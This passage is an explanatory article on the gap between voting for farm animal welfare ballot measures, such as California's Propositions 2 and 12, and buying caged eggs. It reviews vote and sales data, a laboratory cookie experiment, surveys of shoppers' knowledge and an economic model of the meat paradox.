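# The gap between voting for farm animal welfare and buying factory-farmed products

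## Ballot measures on farm animals and the products they govern

In November 2008, about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, a ballot measure against keeping laying hens in small wire cages. At the time, about 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk compares these figures in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, noting that most voters had opposed a product that most shoppers routinely bought. Malone (2016) also puts cage-free and organic eggs at under 10% of the state's egg sales before the vote, but cites earlier work by Lusk, so this is not a second measurement.

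Proposition 2 was an initiative, a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by petition. Florida voters had already banned one form of close confinement for pigs in 2002, and Arizona voters had passed a ban in 2006 that also covered calves. According to Compassion in World Farming (2008), a campaign group, California was the first state to include hens' cages.

### How the animals are kept

A battery cage is a small wire cage for several laying hens, and farmers and economists call the eggs laid in it conventional or caged. *Economic Effects of Proposed Restrictions on Egg-laying Hen Housing in California* (Sumner, Rosen-Molina and colleagues, 2008), a University of California study published four months before the vote, describes a typical cage. It held five to eight hens and was 15 or 16 inches high at the back, with a floor that sloped so the eggs rolled to the front for collection.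 The American egg industry's own guidelines allowed a white hen 67 square inches of floor, less than three quarters of a sheet of letter paper. A hen's wings span about 28 inches and many cages were only 24 inches wide, so even a hen alone in one could not have fully spread her wings. Caged hens also had no nest, perch or litter to dust-bathe in, and their bones weakened from disuse.

Cage-free hens live loose in a barn or in an aviary, which is a barn with tiers of platforms, and some can also go outdoors. Thousands or tens of thousands share a building. They can walk, and they can nest and perch if the building is fitted for it. But Sumner and colleagues also list drawbacks for the hens: generally higher mortality, more feather pecking and cannibalism, more parasites and many broken bones. A cage-free rule gives hens more freedom to move, but whether it improves their health depends a good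 deal on the farm. In the same study, the researchers put the extra cost of production at 20% or more and the price premium in shops at 25% or more, with cage-free eggs often selling for double the price of other eggs.

The furnished cage, a larger cage with perches and a nesting area, falls between the two systems. European Union law required at least 116 square inches per hen in these cages, and California later used the same figure.

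For pigs, the dispute is over gestation crates, stalls in which a pregnant sow cannot turn around. Veal crates confine calves similarly.

### Rules for farms and rules for shops

A production standard governs how farmers inside a state keep their animals, while a sales ban prohibits selling a product made in a forbidden way, wherever the farm is. Faunalytics' *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?* notes that most American farm animal laws are production standards only.

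The distinction matters a great deal for eggs because they are easy to ship. About a third of the shell eggs that Californians ate in 2008 already came from other states, and Proposition 2 was a production standard. Sumner and colleagues therefore predicted that farms in Iowa, Minnesota or Utah would keep their cages and ship more eggs to California. They expected that almost the whole Californian egg industry would disappear within six years and that shoppers would notice little or no change in price.

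If that forecast was right, a Californian could vote yes and expect to keep buying caged eggs at the old price. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Eggs for a buck, buck, buck* (February 2009) argued that a rule covering all eggs sold in the state would have been fairer, because voters would have known they would pay for their decision and might have decided differently. Bovay and Sumner (2013), in *Voter and consumer evaluation of restrictions on farm animal management practices*, think that most voters had not understood the economics and believed the measure would help hens, but they infer this from the result rather than from a poll of voters.

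### What the measures require

California's Proposition 2 (2008) covers pregnant pigs, calves raised for veal and egg-laying hens (State of California, *Text of Proposed Laws*, 2008). From 1 January 2015, nobody may confine these animals on a farm, for all or most of a day, in a way that prevents them from lying down, standing up, fully extending their limbs or turning around freely. For a hen, full extension means spreading both wings without touching the enclosure or another hen. The rule does not apply during transport, veterinary treatment, research, shows or slaughter, or in the week before a sow is due to give birth. Violators face a fine of up to $1,000, up to 180 days in jail, or both. In its official summary for voters, *Proposition 2* (2008), the Legislative Analyst's Office warned of higher costs for some farmers and a possible loss of tax revenue but did not mention the price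 of eggs.

Proposition 2 gives no figure in square inches. Sumner and colleagues read it as the end of conventional cages and probably of furnished ones too. According to Modern Farmer's *Will Giving Hens Better Living Conditions Make Egg Prices Skyrocket?* (2017), the working requirement was 116 square inches per hen by the time the rule took effect, and the cage-free state its backers had intended did not follow. CBS News' *Proposition 12, Farm Animal Space Minimum, Passes* (2018) also states that Proposition 2 did not outlaw cages. Its legal effect was to ban the tightest cages on Californian farms, although people commonly call it a vote to ban caged eggs.

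Two years after the vote on Proposition 2, the California Legislature closed the import loophole with *AB 1437* (2010). From 1 January 2015, the law forbids the sale of a shelled egg for human consumption in California if the hen lived on a farm that does not meet the Proposition 2 standard. Its stated grounds are largely food safety, in particular salmonella in hens under stress. It does not cover liquid egg, pork or veal. The 63% who passed Proposition 2 did not vote on this import rule, which is the part of the law that could raise prices for every Californian egg buyer, and Bovay and Sumner doubt that anyone voting in 2008 foresaw it.

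**Question 3 (Massachusetts, 2016).** Voters decided on a production standard and a sales ban together. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to Prevent Cruelty to Farm Animals* (2016) forbids farmers in the state to confine breeding pigs, veal calves and laying hens cruelly, which it defines by a test of movement like California's. It also forbids businesses to sell eggs, pork or veal from animals kept that way anywhere. This time the text specified 1.5 square feet (216 square inches) of usable floor per hen and defined enclosures more broadly. WATTAgNet's *Massachusetts voters pass a confusing hen welfare law* (2016) points out that the definition names enriched and colony cages as well as battery cages. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Summary of Question 3* (2016) gives 1 January 2022 as the starting date.

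In 2021 the Massachusetts Legislature passed *An Act Further Regulating Hen Welfare and Establishing Uniform Cage-Free Standards*, which extended the law to egg products. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, it also lowered the minimum floor space per hen to 1 square foot in aviaries and other housing where hens can move up and down, but kept it at 1.5 square feet for single-level floors. The Humane League, a campaign group, calls the change an upgrade, though on floor space alone it was a concession to farmers.

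**Proposition 12 (California, 2018).** Ten years after Proposition 2, California's voters approved a stricter law with numbers, dates and a sales ban in it. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Health and Safety Code* text sets the following minimums, on top of the older test of free movement:

- after 31 December 2019, 43 square feet for a veal calf and 144 square inches for a hen;
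- after 31 December 2021, 24 square feet for a breeding pig, and for hens a cage-free system with the floor space that the egg industry's 2017 guidelines recommend.

The law defines a cage-free system as one in which hens roam unrestricted and have scratch areas, perches, nest boxes and dust baths. Workers must also be able to stand on the same floor as the hens while tending them, which prevents large cages from qualifying.

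The sales ban covers shell eggs, liquid eggs, and whole cuts of veal and pork from any state or country. It applies to pork from the offspring of crated sows as well as from the sows themselves, because nearly all pork in shops comes from the offspring. It exempts combination foods such as pizzas, hot dogs, soups and cake mixes, so Californians can still legally buy hot dogs made from the offspring of crated sows. A business has a defence if it relied in good faith on a supplier's written certificate.

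Proposition 12 took full effect later than the dates in its text. The pork industry challenged it up to the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in May 2023. According to Penn State (2025), the law took full effect, including certification of producers, on 1 January 2024. The federal government sued over the egg rules in July 2025. Sentient Media's *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* reports that a judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 and that the latest attempt in Congress to repeal the law failed with the farm bill that summer.

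Published percentages for these votes differ slightly, so the table below uses vote counts where possible. UC Law SF (2008) lists Proposition 2 at 63.5%, but its vote totals give 63.4%. The Proposition 12 figures come from the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2018), and the Massachusetts figures come from Wikipedia's *2016 Massachusetts Question 3*, which cites the state's official count. In Oklahoma, by contrast, farm interests backed the measure to protect against new regulation, and Mercy For Animals celebrated its defeat in *Farmed animals swept the polls this election*.

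| Year | Measure | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Florida, Amendment 10 | Production standard: no gestation crates | Approved |
| 2006 | Arizona, Proposition 204 | Production standard: no gestation crates or veal crates | Approved |
| 2008 | California, Proposition 2 | Production standard: room to move for pregnant pigs, veal calves and hens | Approved, 8,203,769 to 4,731,738 (63.4% yes) |
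| 2016 | Massachusetts, Question 3 | Production standard and sales ban: eggs, pork, veal | Approved, 2,530,143 to 728,654 (77.6% yes) |
| 2016 | Oklahoma, State Question 777 | Constitutional "right to farm" | Rejected, about 60% no |
| 2018 | California, Proposition 12 | Production standard and sales ban: cage-free eggs, minimum space for breeding pigs and veal calves | Approved, 7,551,434 to 4,499,702 (62.7% yes) |

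The yes vote on Proposition 12 ranged by county from 72% in San Francisco to 27% in Modoc County, in the rural north-east of the state. Voters elsewhere have rejected similar measures, most notably in Switzerland in 2022.

### Reading preferences from votes and purchases

Economists infer what people want from what they choose (revealed preference) or from what they say in surveys (stated preference). Suppose a dozen caged eggs cost $1.77 and a dozen cage-free eggs cost a dollar more, which is about what Bovay and Sumner report for 2010. A shopper who buys the caged eggs reveals that the difference, as she understands it, is worth less than a dollar to her, provided she noticed the label and the shop had cage-free eggs. The same shopper might tell an interviewer that she would gladly pay the extra dollar. In Lusk (2018), *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related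 Poultry Production Practices*, over 2,000 American egg buyers made choices in a simulated shop, which is closer to real buying than a plain question but is still a survey. A vote fits neither category neatly. It is a real act that, combined with millions of others, makes law, but the voter pays nothing in the booth and her ballot almost never changes the outcome.

The second idea is the public good, a benefit enjoyed by everyone who values it, whether or not they paid for it. Better lives for hens are a public good among people who care about hens: if someone switches to cage-free eggs, a neighbour who dislikes cages benefits without paying. People are therefore tempted to free ride, which means leaving others to pay for a public good they value. Bovay and Sumner illustrate this with two egg eaters, John and Dan. Each eats the eggs of one hen a year, and moving one hen out of a cage costs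 the customer about $21 a year. Suppose each man values a better life for any hen at $15. If John switches alone, he pays $21 for a benefit worth $15 to him, a loss of $6, so he buys caged eggs, and Dan does the same. Under a ban on cages, each pays $21 but gets two better-housed hens, worth $30 to him, so he is $9 better off. Both therefore vote for the ban but buy caged eggs until it passes.

In general, if the premium is δ and each person values one hen's improvement at γ, the pattern appears whenever γ is between δ/2 and δ. Neither man is confused or hypocritical, but the example shows only that consistent people *could* behave this way, and it applies only if the ban changes how the hens live. AB 1437 and Proposition 12 are bans of that kind. If the forecast about imports was right, Proposition 2 on its own would have cost John and Dan almost nothing and barely helped the hens.

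The mismatch itself has a name. Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, took it into the laboratory with real food and real money. Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, recalls that his colleague Glynn Tonsor called the Californian result an "unfunded mandate": voters had ordered farmers to adopt costlier methods that shoppers had declined to pay for. As a quantity, the vote-buy gap is

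*the share of voters who support banning a product's production method, minus the share of purchases that already avoid that method.*

For California in 2008, the gap is 63% of ballots minus 5 to 10% of eggs, or 53 to 58 percentage points. Because this compares ballots with eggs, a family that eats three dozen eggs a week counts heavily in the egg figure, while a vegan who votes yes counts only in the vote figure. Voters are also only part of the public. About half of the Californians eligible to vote in 2018 did so, and 30% of those eligible voted yes on Proposition 12. The purchases also have to date from before any sales ban takes effect, because once stores can no longer sell caged eggs, buying cage-free ones doesn't show what a shopper prefers.

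## How large the gap is, and whether it is real

Ten years after Proposition 2, the gap in California had narrowed, though researchers disagree about how far. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) compares a 61% yes vote on Proposition 12 with a 14% cage-free share in Nielsen supermarket scanner data, a gap of 47 points. *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation, also uses Nielsen scanner data but puts the cage-free share at 25%, plus 5% for other premium labels such as pasture-raised, and the gap at 33 points.

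The difference may come from the labels. Woolley could identify the hens' housing for only about half of the product codes, and he calculates his shares from those. Counting all the unlabelled eggs as caged would give a much lower cage-free share. Either way, the gap narrowed because cage-free sales grew while the yes vote hardly moved between 2008 and 2018.

Beer and soft drinks have shown a gap similar to the one for eggs. In 1976 Michigan's voters approved compulsory refundable deposits on beer and soft drink containers by 64% to 36%. Vukina and colleagues cite a marketing study by Crosby and others (1981), which found that returnable containers then made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

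| Vote | Voted yes | Purchases that already complied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan 1976, beer containers | 64% | under 15% | over 49 |
| Michigan 1976, soft drink containers | 64% | under 25% | over 39 |
| California 2008, eggs | 63% | 5 to 10% | 53 to 58 |
| California 2018, eggs (Vukina and colleagues) | 61% | 14% | 47 |
| California 2018, eggs (Woolley) | 63% | 30% | 33 |

### Are voters and shoppers the same people?

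Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, suggests that the mismatch arises partly because referendum voters may have different backgrounds and attitudes from grocery shoppers. Vegans are an obvious example, since a ban on cages costs them nothing, as Bovay and Sumner note.

There are too few of them to matter much. Woolley puts the share of Californians who never buy eggs at about 3%, so if every one of them voted yes they would add about 3 points to the gap. He then makes a more generous allowance, and assumes that everyone who bought cage-free eggs also voted for Proposition 12. If *Y* is the yes share and *s* the cage-free share, the yes share among the remaining voters is

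*(Y − s) / (1 − s).*

If 63% voted yes and 30% already bought cage-free eggs or better, then 47% of the people who bought conventional eggs voted to ban them, assuming every cage-free buyer voted yes. The true figure is higher if some cage-free buyers voted no. Using the averages across the 19,061 precincts, 61% and 32%, the result is 43%. The same calculation for 2008, with a cage-free share of 10%, gives 59%.

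The formula assumes that both kinds of shopper vote at the same rate, but a cruder check avoids that assumption. California had about 37 million residents in 2008. If 10% of them, children included, ate only cage-free eggs and another 3% ate no eggs, those two groups totaled 4.8 million people. Proposition 2 received 8.2 million yes votes, so at least 3.4 million must have come from people who ate caged eggs. Bovay and Sumner similarly conclude that the average supporter of Proposition 2 must have been buying conventional eggs, because those eggs had so much of the market.

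Both checks treat a share of eggs as if it were a share of people, which is where heavy buyers come in. Suppose that cage-free buyers eat half as many eggs as everyone else. Then 18% of egg eaters could account for only 10% of sales, and the gap for 2008 would shrink from 53 points to 45. That is a real correction, but it leaves most of the gap standing. (It also barely leaves the crude check standing: 21% of 37 million is 7.8 million, just short of the yes vote.)

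The store scanner records that Woolley uses cover about 58% of grocery and mass-merchandise sales in California and leave out eggs in restaurant meals and processed foods. If restaurants and food manufacturers mostly bought the cheaper eggs, as seems likely, including their purchases would widen the measured gap. But those purchases are weak evidence of consumers' preferences, because diners seldom get to choose how the hens were housed.

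The ballots for Proposition 12 do not fit another version of the objection, that animal lovers make a special effort to vote on animal measures while everyone else skips them. Proposition 12 was seventh on a list of twelve measures, and in the average precinct about 95% of the people who voted for governor also voted on it, roughly the same as for the other prominent measures that year.

### Who votes yes

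County results also suggest that support for California's Proposition 2 extended beyond a small group of voters especially concerned about animals. *Predicting State-Wide Votes on Ballot Initiatives to Ban Battery Cages* (Smithson, Corbin and colleagues, 2014) compared support for the measure across the state's 58 counties. In the paper's simplest model, support was between 4 and 5 points higher in counties where Barack Obama's share of the presidential vote was ten points higher. Obama won 61% of the state's vote, and his voters were too numerous to be mainly vegans and cage-free shoppers.

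It is harder to say how much of this is party loyalty. The link with Obama's share disappeared when Smithson and colleagues included all fifteen of their variables in the model, such as income, religion and ethnicity. With 58 counties and so many overlapping traits, the data cannot separate party from the rest. Education, age and sex mostly made no detectable difference.

More local data support the party pattern. Bovay and Sumner later studied Proposition 2 by precinct and the 2016 Massachusetts measure by town, and Vukina and colleagues report that support in both states rose with the Democratic presidential candidate's share of the vote. Support was lower where more people worked in agriculture. In Florida's 2002 vote on gestation crates, by contrast, Videras (2006) found that religion had strong effects, which were opposite for Catholic and Evangelical populations. Woolley finds that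 support for Proposition 12 varied widely among precincts, with 5% giving it less than about a third of their votes and another 5% giving it more than 80%.

All of these studies use data on places rather than individuals. A precinct where most people voted yes and most eggs sold came from caged hens almost certainly contains people who both voted yes and bought those eggs, but these data can't identify them. Identifying them requires tracking how the same person votes and shops.

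### The cookie experiment

Paul and colleagues did this in their laboratory experiment. Each participant first went shopping, in a small way, and could choose one of four options:

- a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs;
- a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens;
- a snack without animal products;
- nothing.

The participants then voted, in groups of about five or fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left. The researchers repeated this with variations to test different explanations of the gap. *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis version of the study, describes it as the first to reproduce the gap in a laboratory.

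The best single piece of evidence that the gap is real is that, in the control condition, about 80% of the people who had just picked a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. Votes from vegans, differences in turnout and purchases by heavy buyers cannot explain that figure, because it compares each person's vote with their own purchase.

The 80% covers only the buyers of caged-egg snacks, so it is not the vote-buy gap. Lusk, one of the experimenters, reports that when participants saw clear information about the eggs in each cookie, the yes vote exceeded the market share of cage-free snacks by 15 to 20 percentage points. The two results are compatible. If 20 out of 100 people buy the caged-egg cookie and 16 of those vote to ban it, while everyone else buys cage-free and votes yes, the gap is 16 points.

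The laboratory gap, at least with clear labels, is about a third the size of California's in 2008. The labels and the setting may each explain part of the difference. Participants saw all the options at once, which supermarket shoppers seldom do, and people who know that researchers are watching may buy more ethically than they do alone.

#### Large groups and small groups

The different group sizes tested two popular explanations. If people vote yes because a ban helps many more hens than one purchase does, support should rise with the number of people the ban covers. If they vote yes for the satisfaction of it, knowing that their vote won't decide the result, support should also be higher in large groups, where a single vote is less likely to be decisive. Under simple majority rule, if everyone else votes at random, one person decides the result 37.5% of the time in a group of five and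 about 11% of the time in a group of fifty.

The gap was larger in the small groups, the opposite of what both explanations predict.

This may not count for much against the public-good explanation, because a group of fifty is still very small. Even if each cookie contained a whole egg, which is surely too much, fifty cookies would use only as many eggs as one hen lays in about ten weeks. A participant who cared a great deal about hens therefore had little more reason to vote yes in the large group than in the small one, whereas Proposition 12 concerned the eggs of tens of millions of hens. The test is fairer for expressive voting, since the chance of deciding the result did change a lot, although even one chance in nine is far higher than any voter's chance in a state election.

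The other explanations did only slightly better. The thesis found no strong support for any of them, while the published paper reports qualified support for the idea that people lack information about what they are buying. Vukina and colleagues interpret the paper as also giving some support to a bandwagon effect, in which people conform once they learn what others are doing. Lusk writes that the remaining possibility is that people simply have different preferences when they shop and when they vote, though he admits this may not be intellectually satisfying. No treatment in the experiment gave positive evidence for it.

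#### After the ban

Depending on the condition, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing once the cheaper cookie was gone, which is the kind of lost sale egg farmers fear.

Those percentages shouldn't be applied to eggs. A participant who voted yes could avoid the higher price by going without a cookie, which is easy to do, but eggs are a staple. Woolley uses the US Department of Agriculture's estimate that a 1% rise in the price of eggs cuts purchases by only 0.14%. On that estimate, a 30% price rise would take the average American from 25 dozen eggs a year to about 24.

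### Surveys with and without a gap

Outside the laboratory, most comparisons of individuals rely on hypothetical questions. Lusk's *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* summarises an internet survey of over 3,500 people that he ran with Norwood and Tonsor (2019). The survey described social problems in food and farming and asked whether respondents would donate their own money, support government action, or both. Most wanted a combination. Nearly 20% would vote for a law but give nothing themselves.

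That is much lower than 80%, but unlike the 80%, it is a share of all respondents, including those who would have supported neither or both. Respondents could also promise a donation without having to pay it, so some of those who promised one would presumably not have paid. Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2013) recount an older study, by Hamilton, Sunding and Zilberman (2003), in which some people supported a ban on pesticides in agriculture but would not pay extra for pesticide-free food.

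Swedish evidence on eggs points the other way. Carlsson, Frykblom and Lagerkvist (2007), in *Farm Animal Welfare*, reasoned that a shopper who also cares about the eggs other people eat should be willing to pay more for a ban, which changes everyone's eggs, than for her own carton of cage-free eggs. The difference in their survey was not statistically significant, and they concluded that they could not show a market failure. In an earlier version, Lagerkvist, Frykblom and Carlsson (2003) concluded that if one person's choice of eggs does not affect others in this way, consumers are better off choosing for themselves.

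The same team got a similar result for genetically modified (GM) food. In *Consumer Benefits of Labels and Bans on GM Foods* (2007), they found no statistically significant difference between what Swedes would pay for a ban and what they would pay for a labelling scheme that let them avoid such food themselves.

In *Willingness to Pay versus Willingness to Vote*, Waterfield, Kaplan and Zilberman (2020) also studied GM food and found that a standard model, in which people choose what best serves their preferences, can explain most respondents' choices as consumers and as voters. The exceptions tended to favour regulation. People on low incomes and people unsure whether GM food is safe supported it more than their willingness to pay would suggest. In a statement for AAEA's *Would "GMO" Product Labels Lead Consumers to Avoid these Foods*, Kaplan adds that a significant part of the public may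 buy GM products if they are cheaper, even where support for a ban or labels is strong.

These studies are weaker evidence against the gap than they look. A statistically non-significant result does not show that the difference is zero. People can also be consistent and still show a gap, as John and Dan, the two egg eaters, did. And GM food is an imperfect comparison, because a shopper who worries about its safety can protect herself by reading the label, while the label on her own egg carton does nothing for the hens that lay everyone else's eggs.

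The larger difficulty is that surveys rely on what people say they would do, both when voting and when shopping, and surveys and experiments tend to overstate how much shoppers will pay for animal welfare. Vukina and colleagues cite Lai and Yue (2020), who used store data to estimate how much extra people pay for various kinds of eggs and compared the results with earlier experiments. The estimates agreed for organic eggs, but people paid significantly less for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs in stores than the experiments had suggested. A survey that overstates what people will pay for cage-free eggs will understate the gap between their votes and their purchases.

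### What the public thinks the reason is

In 2015 Lusk used his Food Demand Survey to describe California's 2008 vote and egg sales to Americans and ask them, in an open-ended question, why they thought the two differed so much. He then sorted the replies into categories, placing some in more than one.

Nearly half of the respondents, 46%, had no idea or gave no coherent answer. The most common explanation, from 27% of all respondents, was that shoppers didn't know they were buying eggs from caged hens. Another 14% blamed the price of cage-free eggs, which is more noticeable in a store than in a voting booth, and 8% thought that people follow their conscience when they vote but consider their budget when they shop. Others said that cage-free eggs were hard to find (5%) or that shoppers don't care or don't think about hens (4%). About 2% suspected that voters and shoppers were different people.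 A few expected a ban to make cage-free eggs cheaper, so a person could sensibly vote for it while waiting for the price to fall.

Hardly anyone mentioned free riding, which economists often bring up, or the idea that people vote for a ban to stop themselves from backsliding in the store. This is only weak evidence against either explanation, because respondents were asked to explain the behaviour of other people, in another state, seven years earlier, and people can free ride without describing it that way. The survey is better evidence of what the public finds plausible. Ignorance was the most common explanation by a wide margin, and Paul and colleagues also gave it qualified support.

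## What shoppers know, and what they avoid knowing

Californians who read Proposition 2 in 2008 read about animals without room to turn around or spread their limbs. In a shop, eggs from hens kept this way usually come in a carton that doesn't mention housing. The trade calls them "conventional" eggs, which doesn't tell shoppers how the hens were housed either. For *Do Consumers Really Know What Cage-Free Is and What It Entails?*, Caputo, Staples and colleagues asked 961 American egg buyers in November 2022 for the first word that came to mind when they heard various terms for eggs. People often answered "inhumane", "cruel" or "sad" for "caged" eggs, but "normal", "regular" or "traditional" for "conventional" eggs, which are the same eggs.

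### What shoppers know about eggs

Many shoppers think farms have already changed. In his 2017 survey, Lusk asked egg eaters what share of American hens were cage-free. Among those who had received no extra information, only 34% correctly chose the lowest range, under 20%, and 22% thought it was at least half. Nearly a third believed at least half of the eggs they bought were cage-free, far more than was possible given cage-free eggs' market share. Some were probably giving themselves too much credit, but anyone who sincerely believed her answer could vote to ban cages and see no conflict with her shopping.

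Shoppers also credit cage-free eggs with advantages they don't have. In the survey by Caputo and colleagues, 64% agreed that eggs from animal-friendly farms are healthier for people, though the nutritional value is nearly identical. A majority thought cage-free farms were better for the environment, though they need more land and other resources, and 57% thought they had lower hen mortality, though it is generally higher without cages. These mistakes all make cage-free eggs seem better than they are, so a perfectly informed public might buy fewer of them.

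Shoppers do know which eggs are worse for hens. On average, Lusk's respondents rated hen welfare at 3.98 out of 5 for eggs with a cage-free label and 2.83 for eggs with no label. But their beliefs about hen welfare made less difference to what they would pay than their beliefs about health, taste, safety or cost.

To test how information affects shoppers' choices, Lusk randomly assigned people to see no extra information, a pair of videos showing caged and cage-free barns, a comparison chart from the Coalition for Sustainable Egg Supply, or a chart from the Humane Society of the United States, a campaign group. Everyone then chose between cartons of eggs in a simulated shop.

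| Information | Mean premium people would pay, per dozen | Median premium | Share choosing cage-free at equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.16 | $0.30 | 64% |
| Videos | $1.30 | $0.45 | 61% |
| Coalition chart | $2.40 | $0.25 | 65% |
| Humane Society chart | $1.86 | $0.29 | 65% |

The charts raised the average premium because some people became willing to pay much more, but the typical shopper's premium barely changed. Price affected choices far more than the charts did. Lusk projected that, without extra information, 64% of shoppers would choose cage-free eggs at the same price as unlabelled ones, 45% if they cost 50 cents more and 33% if they cost a dollar more. The 64% almost exactly matches the yes vote on Proposition 2. That may be a coincidence, since the survey was national and took place nine years later, but we would expect it if many people voted as though cage-free eggs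 would cost them nothing extra.

Ignorance therefore seems to explain at most part of the gap. The cookie experiment also supports this, since a gap remained even with clear labels.

### What people say they would pay, and what they pay

Lusk's shoppers were making hypothetical purchases. *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Organic and Animal Welfare Product Attributes* (Lai and Yue, 2020) compared ten American experiments with store sales. The median premium for animal welfare in those experiments was 41% of the ordinary price. The only experiment on eggs found that people would pay 21 cents more per dozen for cage-free eggs from hens with outdoor access.

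The store estimates come from Nielsen scanner records from 2011 to 2017, limited to weeks in which a store sold both organic and cage-free eggs. They use prices and market shares to estimate what a representative shopper at each store would pay for each feature. The median was 0.4 cents an egg for cage-free, or about 5 cents a dozen, and 3.4 cents an egg for organic, or 41 cents a dozen. For pasture-raised, it was slightly below zero.

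The organic figure roughly matched the experiments, so the store method probably doesn't underestimate everything. Lai and Yue suggest that experiments on animal welfare may suffer from social desirability bias, where people give the answer that makes them look good. Another plausible explanation is that an experiment makes people look at the words "cage-free", while a hurried shopper may never read them. Scanner data can't show whether a shopper didn't care about the label or didn't notice it.

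The premium is near zero for the representative shopper, but about 35% of Lusk's respondents fell into a group that would pay around $3 extra a dozen. Most of the rest would pay 30 cents or less.

Some people will also pay for animal welfare when the money is real. In an experiment by Albrecht and colleagues (2017), 37% of participants would pay 25 euros or more to move a living hen from intensive to organic farming, and the average was 14 euros. In John and Dan's example, a year's cage-free eggs from one hen cost about $21 extra. So a substantial minority would pay roughly that much to help a particular hen, though they made the choice once, in a laboratory, rather than every week.

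### The meat paradox

Some shoppers may know little because they would rather not know. Psychologists call caring about animals while eating them the meat paradox. *An economic model of the meat paradox* (Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich, 2020) cites a poll in which two thirds of Americans agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering should be as important as a person's.

Someone who believes this has a reason to feel guilty if she knows how farms produced her dinner. She can avoid finding out, stop eating meat, or change how she thinks about it. She might decide that cows don't feel much, or keep the animal and the food apart in her mind, which is easier when the menu says "pork" instead of "pig". She might also tell herself that eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice, the four justifications that psychologists hear most often.

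Meat eaters do tend to attribute less of a mind to the animals they eat. Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people rated chickens, cows and sheep as more edible and less intelligent than dogs, cats and horses. By itself this proves little, because people who sincerely think that cows feel little may eat more beef for that reason. The better evidence comes from experiments that change what people eat, or expect to eat, without telling them anything new about animals. As Hestermann and colleagues recount them:

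- Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) offered participants either beef jerky or dried nuts, and later asked them about animals. The jerky group expressed less moral concern for animals, particularly cows. Their beliefs about cows' intelligence and capacity for pain did not differ significantly.
- Bastian and colleagues told participants that they would soon eat either cold roast beef or slices of apple. Those who expected beef gave cows lower ratings for mental capacity.
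- Bratanova and colleagues (2011) described a tree kangaroo, an animal the participants didn't know. When the description mentioned that people commonly eat it, participants thought it less able to suffer. Whether it mentioned the animal's death, or hunting as the cause, made no difference.

In one of the two beef experiments, eating changed how much people cared but not what they believed, while in the other, expecting to eat changed what they believed. Either change would ease the conflict, but only the change in belief is a kind of ignorance. None of the three experiments used eggs, which may cause less guilt than beef because getting an egg doesn't require killing the hen.

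Evidence that people avoid information is more consistent. In *Willful Ignorance*, Lusk (2017) summarises a survey of 1,000 people in Oklahoma that he ran with Eryn Bell and Bailey Norwood. When offered a picture of how pregnant hogs live, about a third chose to look at a blank screen instead, and avoiding guilt was one motive. In *Ignorance of Food-Animal Minds*, Leach and colleagues (2022) found that people committed to eating meat were quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals. They treated information about pets' minds much as everyone else did, so the difference was not simply due to a lack of interest in animals.

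### When beliefs depend on the price

Hestermann and colleagues turn this psychology into an economic model. A person chooses an amount of meat, *c*, at price *p*, to maximise

*U(c) − pc − ωxc.*

Here *U(c)* is her enjoyment of the meat, *x* is the suffering she believes each unit causes, and *ω* is how guilty that suffering makes her feel. Guilt works like a tax, adding *ωx* in discomfort to the price *p* of each unit. The true amount of suffering doesn't enter the formula, so she gains by believing that animals suffer less. When she receives bad news about farms, she can accept it or suppress it, which takes mental effort *k*. She can't fool herself completely, because she knows that she tends to suppress bad news.

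A small example shows the role of price. Let *U(c)* be *10c − c²/2* and *ω* be 1, so that she eats *10 − p − x* units. Farming causes suffering of either 2 or 0, with equal odds, and she receives the bad news that it is 2. If she habitually denies bad news, she believes the average, 1. Denial itself lowers her utility by 6.

At a price of 2, she would eat 6 units if she accepted the news and 7 if she denied it. Denial raises her satisfaction from 18 to 24.5, and this gain of 6.5 is just enough to make denial worthwhile. At a price of 7, she would eat so little that she would have hardly any guilt to escape, so she accepts the news and eats 1 unit. She would have eaten 2 if her belief had stayed at 1. A higher price reduces meat eating both directly and by making people more realistic.

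People who like meat most gain most from denying that farm animals suffer, so they would be expected to deny it more. This fits a survey of 3,054 people that Treich presented, in which respondents underestimated the suffering of farm animals, and those who ate more meat underestimated it more. The survey can't rule out that people ate more meat because they already believed the animals suffered less.

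Denial alone should produce no votes for a cage ban from people who buy caged eggs, because someone who has persuaded herself that hens are fine has little reason to want one. To explain the yes votes, something about voting must overcome the denial. Hestermann and colleagues suggest that *k* may depend on the setting. It is easy not to think about hens in front of a shelf of plain cartons, and harder when reading a ballot measure that is only about them. Hestermann and colleagues also show that the person in their model is better off when farms cause less suffering, because she has less guilt to feel or suppress. This gives her a self-interested reason to want a ban, as long as it doesn't raise prices too much.

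If this is right, a campaign that makes hens harder to ignore should affect shopping too. Hestermann and colleagues cite Norwood and Lusk (2011), who found that demand for free-range eggs in California rose by 180% during the ballot period, though from a tiny market share.

The model suits meat better than eggs. In the model, people can relieve their guilt only by eating less or deceiving themselves. Egg buyers can also choose the higher-welfare carton next to their usual one, which makes it harder to explain why so few did.

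### Does informing people change what they buy?

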